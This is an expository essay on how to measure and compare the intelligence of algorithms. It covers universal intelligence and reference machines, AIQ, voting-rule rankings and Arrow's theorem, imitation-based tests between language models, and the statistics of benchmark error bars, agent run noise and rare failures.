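The machines in these proofs are contrived. A sensible tester would not choose Hibbard's, which has a special instruction for one environment. Legg and Hutter had already warned that changing the reference machine could change the order of agents, and proposed using only simple machines, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents that can deal with a wide range of environments, and reported that natural choices had little effect on the order of the simple agents they considered.

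This defence deals with the most extreme examples, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it relies on simplicity, which the reference machine was supposed to define. To compare the simplicity of two machines, we have to describe both in some language, and a different language might reverse the order. Legg and Hutter mention an attempt by Markus Müller to identify the simplest universal machines objectively, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter still saw no answer in sight.

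The other weakness is that reasonable machines also give environments different weights. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares two programming languages. Lisp is convenient for working with lists, so environments built from lists have short programs and get more weight. Prolog is built around logical rules, so it would favour environments with a logical structure. Someone trying to raise an agent's score quickly would improve different skills depending on the language. Both languages are natural choices for a programmer, and there is no special reason to prefer either.

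Another approach is to choose a machine that suits the real world. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the world as closely as possible, so that the probability of each challenge matches how often it occurs. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Legg and Hutter suggest measuring the length of programs that can consult background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, in which short programs usually respond to similar actions in similar ways. He also sets lower and upper limits on program length, so that no single environment dominates and the number of environments is finite.

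These proposals would probably give more useful scores than an abstract machine would. But they add knowledge of which problems occur in our world, so simplicity alone no longer determines the weights.

### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a test that runs on a computer and gives an agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs from random bits and let the agent interact with the environment each program produces, which avoids having to calculate each environment's complexity. A program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs appear more often and the tester can just average the rewards. The weights differ slightly from Legg and Hutter's because every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, not just the shortest one.

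Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. The symbols move a pointer left or right along a row of numbers, increase or decrease a number, read, write, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can be unpredictable. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. They scale the reward to between −100 and +100.

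Some programs never finish a turn, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps on one turn. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The limit makes the test practical but also removes every environment that needs longer calculations. Legg and Veness note that faster computers will allow higher limits and more accurate estimates.

The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. For every environment that gives a reward of 50 for some behaviour, there is an equally likely one that gives −50, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. Legg and Veness run each program both ways, which reduces the effect of chance on the estimate. They also group programs by features such as length, and run more trials on groups with more variable results. This made the test about four times as efficient.

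To compare two agents, they run both on the same programs, so that neither can win merely because it had an easier sample. They consider this especially important when a designer decides whether to accept a new version of an agent, because the two versions will probably find the same environments hard.

Legg and Veness applied the test to several artificial agents, using trials of different lengths. They sampled environments at random, so they didn't have to search for the most heavily weighted ones, but the scores still depend on the choice of BF as the reference machine. They expected this choice to matter for ordinary learning algorithms, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless. One way to check would be to test the same agents with several reference machines and compare the rankings.

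### Should simple problems count most?

Hibbard questions whether simpler environments deserve more weight. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the environments in an intelligence test are questions. Longer programs can pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. He accepts that weights can't keep increasing with program length when there are infinitely many environments, because they must approach zero for their sum to be finite. But a lucky first move in a very simple environment may add more to an agent's score than skilful play in a difficult one.

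Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. (The exact figure depends on the reference machine, which may have no programs that short.) A genius who was careless with very simple tasks would therefore score badly. They also doubt that an agent that solves every environment with a complexity of up to 20 bits, but none above that, is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all of them.

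Giving more weight to complex environments does not solve the problem, because a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that is full of intricate patterns but always gives the maximum reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe another, in which an agent sees only a simple part unless it makes one particular sequence of *n* choices between two actions, which leads to the difficult part. If *n* is 20, an agent that chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of reaching the difficult part.

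Hernández-Orallo had already developed the C-Test, in which people continue series of letters. For example, the series a, d, g, j continues with m. The test measures the difficulty of each question by its Kt complexity. It uses only questions whose simplest explanation is much simpler than any alternative, which makes the right answer less dependent on the reference machine. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other work showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the C-Test could not be universal.

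Their 2010 proposal is an "anytime" test, in which the agent acts and receives rewards. They want it to work for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability. The examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves as the test continues. Every environment must react quickly to the agent's actions, distinguish between better and worse agents, and be balanced so that scores from different environments can be combined fairly. The test also adapts to the agent's level, so a capable agent does not spend most of its time on trivial problems. In effect, an environment's weight depends partly on who is taking the test.

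### People and Q-learning take the same test

In the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) compared people and a learning program on a simplified prototype of such a test. The prototype did not adapt to the agent's level. Each environment was a small network of cells, and on every turn the agent could stay where it was or move to a connected cell. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern. The agent received a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative reward for sharing one with Evil. An agent that moved at random had an expected average reward of 0, and the highest possible average was 1.

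The participants were 20 doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department. Each went through seven environments with three to nine cells, and had 20 to 80 turns in each. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It took the same 20 tests, with the same movements by Good and Evil.

| | People | Q-learning |
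|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead over people. The experiment therefore can't show which did better, but it is hard to reconcile with a large lead for people on this test.

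People and Q-learning both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, which suggests that the test measured something related to learning. But Insa Cabrera does not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and assumes that people are far more intelligent. Insa Cabrera therefore concludes that the prototype can evaluate each kind of system separately, but can't place both on one scale.

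Several features of the experiment may have helped the program. Insa Cabrera chose the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions, on environments of various types. The instructions told the participants to collect positive rewards, but not how to get them, and most said they understood how the exercises worked only about halfway through. They also found the colours of the cells distracting. But Q-learning learns slowly. In a separate trial in one eight-cell environment, it took thousands of turns to average about 0.625 and overtake a program that simply followed Good. Insa Cabrera thought longer tests might only increase Q-learning's advantage over people.

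Insa Cabrera suspects that the weighting is the main fault. If simple environments are much more likely to be chosen, a test will hardly ever include one where an agent can use what it learned earlier or benefit from cooperating with others, and people are especially good at both. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The seven environments had fixed numbers of cells, and the patterns of Good and Evil were short by design, so the prototype did not really sample environments according to their simplicity. The scores are therefore stronger evidence against this test than against weighting by simplicity.

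The thesis recommends environments that allow for accumulated knowledge and social behaviour, and that include other learning programs as characters. That would probably raise people's scores relative to Q-learning's. But if testers choose the environments because people do better in them, the result can't be evidence that people are more intelligent. And for two new algorithms, there may be no agreed ranking to check the test against.

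## Can two algorithms be ranked directly, without a score for each?

Weights are hard to justify, so some researchers do without overall scores and treat the tasks as voters. Each task counts as one vote for whichever algorithm did better on it, and nobody has to decide how many points at chess are worth one point at translation. With only two algorithms, this is the win count described earlier. With three, it may not produce a ranking at all:

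| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A | B | C |
| Poker | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

If algorithm A beats B at chess and translation, B beats C at chess and poker, and C beats A at poker and translation, the results form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three comparisons. Condorcet described cycles like this among voters in 1785.

Cycles also occur in real test results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using measures of performance rather than tasks as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

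### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no other voting rule fully solves this problem. Suppose there are at least three algorithms and a finite number of tasks, at least two, and we want a rule that turns any possible set of task results into one overall ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If A does better than B on every task, A ranks above B.
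- **Independence.** The order of A and B depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on any third algorithm.
- **No dictator.** No single task settles every comparison by itself.

Majority voting meets the three conditions but sometimes gives a cycle instead of a ranking. Many benchmarks use the win rate, the share of all its comparisons with other models that a model wins. This always gives a ranking, but it violates independence, as Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show with an example of nine tasks:

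| Number of tasks | Order of A, B and C | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B each win 10 comparisons, so they tie. After D joins, A has 16 wins and B has 19, so B ranks above A. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, apparently by mistake, but the order is the same either way.) The results between A and B haven't changed on any task, and A still beats B on six of the nine.

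### An election with infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of voters. Alexander avoids it by using an infinite list of environments, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. We then need a rule for which sets of environments are enough to win the election. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a collection of "winning" sets that satisfies four conditions:

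1. The empty set does not win.
2. If we add environments to a winning set, the larger set also wins.
3. The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
4. For every set, either that set wins or the set of all other environments wins.

Algorithm A ranks above algorithm B if the environments in which A earns more than B form a winning set, and below B if the environments in which B earns more than A do. They rank equally if the environments in which they earn the same form a winning set.

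Exactly one of these verdicts always holds. Every environment belongs to exactly one of the three sets. Two sets can't both win, because by condition 3 the empty set would then win, which is impossible. If none of the sets won, by condition 4 the complement of each would win. But no environment is in all three complements, so the empty set would again win.

The ranking is also transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A earns more than B throughout one winning set, and B earns more than C throughout another, so A earns more than C in every environment the two sets share. These shared environments form a winning set by condition 3, so the set of all environments in which A earns more than C is also a winning set by condition 2.

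Majority voting gives cycles because it breaks condition 3. In the first table, chess and translation are enough for A to beat B, and chess and poker are enough for B to beat C. The only task in both majorities is chess, which is not a majority of the three tasks by itself.

If there are finitely many environments, an ultrafilter always has a dictator. Applying condition 3 repeatedly shows that the environments shared by all the winning sets form a winning set. This set can't be empty, so it contains some environment e. The set of all environments except e can't win, since every winning set contains e, so by condition 4 the set containing only e is a winning set. Intelligence would then mean reward in a single environment, where a recording can match any agent.

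With infinitely many environments, there can be infinitely many winning sets, and repeating condition 3 never covers them all. Ultrafilters without a dictator, called free ultrafilters, then exist. Alexander relies on a 1972 theorem by Kirman and Sondermann, which matches every voting rule that meets unanimity and independence to an ultrafilter. The theorem assumes voters may rank the candidates in any way in each election. But an environment's votes on different pairs of agents depend on each other, so Alexander acknowledges that other solutions might exist.

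### Teams

This comparison is simple enough to let us prove general facts about agents. Suppose that a team of A and B acts as A if its first observation is an even number and as B if it is an odd number. Alexander proves that the team ranks level with A or with B. By condition 4, either the environments that start with an even number win or those that start with an odd number do. If the even ones win, the team ranks level with A because it earns the same as A in all of them. The result also holds for a team that waits until A and B would act differently before choosing which to follow.

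Suppose A does perfectly in even environments and fails in odd ones, while B does the reverse. The team does perfectly in all of them but still ranks no higher than the better of its two members, which is strange for a measure of general intelligence. Alexander calls the comparison a "rather monolithic approximation" of real-world intelligence, and this example supports that description.

Averages have a different problem with teams. In the following invented example, even and odd environments count equally:

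| Agent | Even environments | Odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 90 | 69.5 |
| B | 90 | 49 | 69.5 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 50 | 30 |

A team that acts as A in even environments and as B in odd ones scores 49 everywhere. A team built the same way from C and D scores 50, although C and D have much lower averages than A and B. In a ranking based on an ultrafilter, if A ranks above C and B ranks above D, the team of A and B always ranks above the team of C and D. Alexander's proof works because the ranking depends only on which algorithm wins in each environment, not on the size of the win.

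### Why finite testing has no effect on the verdict

Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can win. No single environment wins, so by condition 4 the set of all the others does. By condition 3, that set still wins after we remove any finite number of other environments. The environments left out can't also form a winning set, because they don't overlap with the set that remains.

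So if A ranks above B, we could reverse the result in a trillion environments and A would still rank above B. A tester who has watched B win in a trillion environments can't tell which algorithm ranks higher without assuming some connection between those environments and the untested ones.

With weights that shrink as environments become more complex, such as those of Legg and Hutter, results in a finite set of environments can decide the comparison. Alexander, like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, objects that simple environments then count for too much. A free ultrafilter removes this preference, but only by making every finite set of environments irrelevant.

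A proof could still settle some comparisons. If A earns more than B in all but finitely many environments, A ranks above B under every free ultrafilter. But if each earns more than the other in infinitely many environments, A ranks higher under some free ultrafilters and B under others. The choice of ultrafilter then matters as much as the choice of reference machine did before.

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but also, in a precise sense, that nobody can construct one, so nobody can make that choice by writing one down. Alexander accepts that the comparison is purely theoretical. The comparison also doesn't help with the 64-bit questions. There are only finitely many of them, so with any ultrafilter on them, the result would depend on a single question.

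### Voting rules for benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks have finitely many tasks, so any way of ranking models on them must give up one of Arrow's conditions or sometimes fail to give a ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) argues that voting rules are still better than some common alternatives, including Elo. Elo, the chess rating system, predicts each result from the difference between two players' ratings. Suppose A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. If ten copies of B take part, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

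Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. All nine rules ranked the agent Rainbow first, even though the agents' order was different in every game. GPT-4 also came first under every rule on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. So when one algorithm is clearly ahead, the choice of voting rule may not matter, at least for first place.

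The choice mattered more in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players from about 28,000 games and used the ranking to predict the results of 3,000 others. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many opponents they beat in head-to-head comparisons, made the fewest errors. It did significantly better than Elo, but another voting rule, Borda, did significantly worse.

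They prefer maximal lotteries, which give each algorithm a probability of being the winner. In a head-to-head vote, an algorithm drawn with these probabilities gets, on average, at least as many votes as one picked in any other way. If one algorithm beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1. In the cycle of chess, poker and translation, each algorithm gets 1/3, which correctly reflects that the votes do not favour any of them.

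### Varied tests give less stable rankings

A test of general intelligence should include very different tasks, but Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more varied tasks tend to give less stable rankings. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most change the order of those top models. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of the list.

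Zhang and Hardt also studied seven benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of the right answers on a task with random ones, which reduces the differences between models on that task but should leave their order on it unchanged. The more the models' order varied between tasks, the more these replacements changed the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of change and 0.77 on another. The analysis included artificial benchmarks, some with the same order on every task and some with random scores, which may have strengthened the correlation. They searched for the changes that would alter the ranking most, so ordinary additions to a benchmark would probably alter it less.

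*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that adding other models can't affect a majority comparison between A and B, because the comparison uses only A's and B's results. Someone who just wants to know whether B beats A can therefore avoid this instability. But the answer still depends on which tasks the benchmark includes and how it divides them.

Cycles may also be fairly rare in practice. Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of models and measures on MMLU, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

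One explanation is that the models often fit on a line, for example from small to large, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from some point on that line. Of any three models, the middle one is then never the worst on any measure. This rules out a cycle like the one in the first table, where each algorithm is worst at something. This is encouraging, but the voters were measures of performance on the same questions, and tasks as different as poker and translation may not fit this pattern as well.

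When there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model. If there is none, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the first table, that group contains all three algorithms.

The voters can also be models or people. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank each other's answers, then combined the votes in several ways. The Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the votes on the fewest pairs, came closest to human rankings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) warns that a single ranking can hide disagreement among people. In its example, 40% of users dislike all of the top three models. It recommends voting rules that give such a large group some representation near the top.

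### Can B tell A from another copy of B?

The comparisons so far all require someone to choose the tasks. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes letting one of the algorithms do this. B exchanges messages with an unknown partner, which is another copy of B with probability 1/2 and otherwise A, with instructions to imitate B. At the end, B guesses which it was. A ranks at least as high as B, written A ≥ B, if

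$$\Pr[B \text{ guesses correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small margin. A ranks strictly higher if A ≥ B but B can't imitate A equally well.

This generalises the Turing test: B replaces both the human judge and the human whom the machine imitates. Mitropolsky argues that if B can't find any difference, A can do everything B can do, as far as B can tell. The test also has no fixed list of questions that could leak into a model's training data.

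Two months later, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) developed the idea in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. They note that a stricter definition would require A's imitation to match B after every possible message, but nobody could test this because there are infinitely many messages. Letting B choose the messages makes the comparison practical, but a difference that B never looks for doesn't count.

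The same problem makes it hard to prove that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A can do whatever B can do, and B can imitate C, then A can also imitate C. A has only shown that it can fool B, and C might ask questions that B would never ask. Mitropolsky's original proof let the examiner consult another copy of itself and relied on what a competent examiner could do rather than what it would do.

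The later paper proves that A ≥ C under more precise conditions. B must sometimes tell its partner to imitate C and then question it just as it would when imitating C. B's imitation of C as an examiner must be close to the real thing. A must also imitate C at least as well when asked directly as when it is imitating B imitating C. If B makes this request with probability ζ, the margins combine as

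$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{\zeta} + \beta + \gamma + \delta,$$

where α and β are the margins for A ≥ B and B ≥ C, and γ and δ allow for small failures of the other two conditions. For example, if ζ is 0.1 and we want ε to be 0.1, we could set β, γ and δ to 0.025 each. α could then be at most 0.0025, so B must guess correctly no more than 50.25% of the time against A. To measure that rate with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point would take about 40,000 conversations.

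### Imitation and intelligence

Algorithm A can be more capable than algorithm B and still fail to imitate it. Suppose A answers all the 64-bit questions correctly, and B gets 20% of them wrong with no pattern known to A. B asks 20 random questions and compares the replies with its own answers. Another copy of B would match every time, but if A gives the right answers, it has only about a 1% chance of matching all 20. B can't imitate A either, because A could detect the mistakes. Neither ranks at least as high as the other, so Mitropolsky's original claim that any two agents are comparable is wrong. The later paper claims only a partial ordering.

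Mitropolsky and colleagues give a simpler example, in which every copy of B knows a password and asks its partner for it. An agent that has never met B will fail, however intelligent it is. They therefore propose a version in which A can question a copy of B before the test. A could then ask for the password. But it still couldn't learn a set of mistakes that has no pattern and covers 20% of 2⁶⁴ questions.

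The result also depends on B's skill as an examiner. If B always guesses by tossing a coin, it is right half the time, so every algorithm, even one that never replies, ranks at least as high as B. A third algorithm could act as examiner instead, and Mitropolsky and colleagues show that transitivity is then easier to prove. But the ranking would depend on the choice of examiner, much as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine.

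Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models and calculated an Elo-like score for each. The scores separated the models into levels that broadly agreed with standard benchmarks, which suggests that skill at imitation correlates with other abilities in these models. This is only weak evidence about algorithms in general, because all nine models came from the same period and were probably trained on text by or about each other.

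In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro pretended to be Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude asked whether Gemini was performing, Gemini admitted that an earlier answer had been theatrical, and Claude wrongly concluded it was talking to another copy of itself. This looks more like acting skill than general intelligence. But the examiners also asked about science and logic. When the researchers told them to ignore identity and style and ask about substance, the relationships between the models remained largely stable, although some models' results changed.

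## How much does a random sample of inputs tell us?

If a tester can settle on an input distribution, comparing two algorithms becomes much easier. The tester draws inputs at random from that distribution, gives each one to both A and B, and averages B's score minus A's. This average estimates B's lead, which is B's weighted average score over all inputs minus A's. The number of draws needed does not depend on how many inputs exist.

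### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1. On any input, B's score minus A's is then a number D between −1 and 1, and B's lead *m* is the average of D over the input distribution. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that if we average *n* independent draws of a quantity that always lies in an interval of width *w*, then

$$P\big(|\text{sample average} - m| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/w^2}.$$

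Here *w* is 2, so the right-hand side is 2e^(−*n*ε²/2). If the chance of an error of ε or more should be at most δ, we set this expression equal to δ and solve for *n*:

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof first bounds the chance that the sample average exceeds *m* by at least ε. For any positive *t*, this happens only if the product of the *n* factors e^(*t*(D − *m*)), one for each draw, is at least e^(*tn*ε). Hoeffding showed that each factor averages at most e^(*t*²/2) when D lies in an interval of width 2. Because the draws are independent, the product averages at most e^(*nt*²/2). A positive quantity is at least *k* times its average with probability at most 1/*k*, so the chance of such an overestimate is at most e^(*nt*²/2 − *tn*ε). This bound is smallest at *t* = ε, where it equals e^(−*n*ε²/2). The same bound holds for underestimates, which accounts for the factor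 of 2.

| Precision (ε) | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 738 | 2,902 |
| 0.05 | 2,952 | 11,607 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 | 290,174 |

Cutting the risk of error from one in 20 to one in a million takes only about four times as many inputs, but making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many.

The formula does not include the size of the input space, so the table is the same for 64-bit questions, prompts of 1,000 tokens and an infinite set of environments, provided the tester can draw from the distribution and score each result. In the 64-bit example, B's true lead is ten percentage points. With 2,952 random questions, the observed lead has at least a 95% chance of falling between 5 and 15 points, which is enough to show that B is ahead. At a billion questions per second, this test takes about three millionths of a second,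 while trying every question would take 585 years.

Hoeffding's formula is also conservative, because it allows for D to have the largest possible variance, which is 1. In the example, A and B agree on 80% of questions, so D is usually zero and its variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19. If we treat the sample average as following a bell curve, about 290 questions give a precision of five points.

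### Error bars for model evaluations

People who evaluate language models mostly use the bell curve. They calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the mean score to get a 95% confidence interval. Miller (2024) explains how to do this properly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population of questions, so that the score estimates a skill and not just performance on those questions.

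Questions that come in groups can give less information than the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and one misreading of a passage may lead to several wrong answers. When Miller allowed for this with data from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same thing could happen with the 64-bit questions. If a tester picked ten of the 256 kinds and asked 100 questions of each, and each algorithm was either always right or always wrong on a kind, the 1,000 questions would give no more information than ten questions, one of each kind.

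Miller also recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, as we did with D. If A and B instead answered separate samples, the variance would be 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, compared with 0.19 for the paired differences. Pairing therefore roughly halves the number of questions needed. It helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, it comes to

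$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here Δ is the smallest lead worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. If a model's answers to the same question vary, this adds to V, but averaging k answers per question divides the added variance by k. In Miller's example, where V = 1/9 and repeated answers don't vary, detecting a lead of three points takes 969 questions. For A and B, where V = 0.19 and the lead is ten points, it takes about 150.

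Error bars can change the result of a comparison. Miller imagines two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 points in programming and 2.7 in multilingual mathematics, but the confidence intervals for both leads include zero. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, a larger mathematics test, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so only its lead is statistically significant.

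Confidence intervals based on the bell curve are unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results, with known true accuracies, on tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when a model gets every question right. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval, which in this example runs from about 84% to 100%.

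### Answers that vary from run to run

So far we have assumed that A and B each always give the same answer to the same question, but language models often don't. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the prediction noise this causes from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise, so reducing the data noise takes more questions.

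Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so repeating questions often helps a lot. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, if a model gets half of them right, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect only leads of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

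Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a single question is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of them. For a test with 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance.

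Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed list of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). It summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly on the list but not on the population. A claim about general intelligence should be based on at least the wider interval.

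Run-to-run variation is a particular problem for AI agents because they take many steps to complete a task, and a small difference early on can change the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 attempts, in which scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. Published improvements are often only two or three points.

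Several papers estimate how many runs are needed to compare agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends running each agent about nine times to detect a two-point improvement and 36 times to detect a one-point improvement. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which studied coding agents on one task, found that detecting an upgrade of the underlying model took about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart took between 39 and 113.

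*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates how many runs are needed to distinguish between methods that automatically improve agents, using the leads reported in nine earlier papers. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, identifying the lower-quartile lead of 1.2 points would take 181 independent runs of each method. The median lead of 3.4 points would take 23, and the upper-quartile lead of 6.6 points would take 6. As in Hoeffding's formula, the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so a lead 5.5 times as large needs about a thirtieth of the runs.

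Many published comparisons lack such analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that their creators rarely used statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also reports that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning their creators used whatever questions were easy to get.

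Convenience sampling is harder to fix. A standard error measures only the chance variation in random draws. If a benchmark uses questions from old exams because they are available, adding more of them will shrink the error bars around the average for old exams, but that average may be far from the one the tester wants. Miller's imaginary population is a useful assumption, but for most benchmarks nobody drew the questions from it at random.

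### What a sample is likely to miss

An accurate average is compatible with rare, serious failures. Suppose an algorithm fails on a random input with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

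After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

The same rule applies to losses, the questions that B gets wrong and A gets right. If 2,952 random questions include no losses, then losses probably make up less than about 0.1% of all 64-bit questions, but 0.1% is still more than 10¹⁶ questions. To show by random sampling that losses are rarer than one question in 2⁶⁴, as dominance requires, the tester would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ draws, three times as many as trying every question once.

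In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A component that keeps an airliner flying should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this takes three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation. A thousand simulators running at once would still need 3,400 years.

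Combining several programs does not avoid this problem unless engineers can show that the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 flights, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion flights. Checking a rate of one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 trials. But programmers working separately may make the same mistake on the same difficult input, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Checking directly that all three programs fail together only once in a billion flights would take about three billion trials.

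Rare failures can also reverse a comparison of averages if they are severe enough. Suppose B gains 0.1 points over A on a typical input but loses a million points on one input in a million. B then scores about 0.9 points lower than A on average. A tester who draws 73,778 inputs has a 93% chance of seeing none of the disastrous ones, and would then conclude that B is ahead by 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality requires scores with known limits, and the number of inputs needed grows with the square of the distance between those limits.

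### Forecasting rare failures

A yes/no record of failures contains little information when every entry is "no". In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be 0.0001 for a query that a yes/no test would almost always record as "no".

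The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, so that the highest of 1,000 queries counts as one in 1,000, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among a much larger number of queries.

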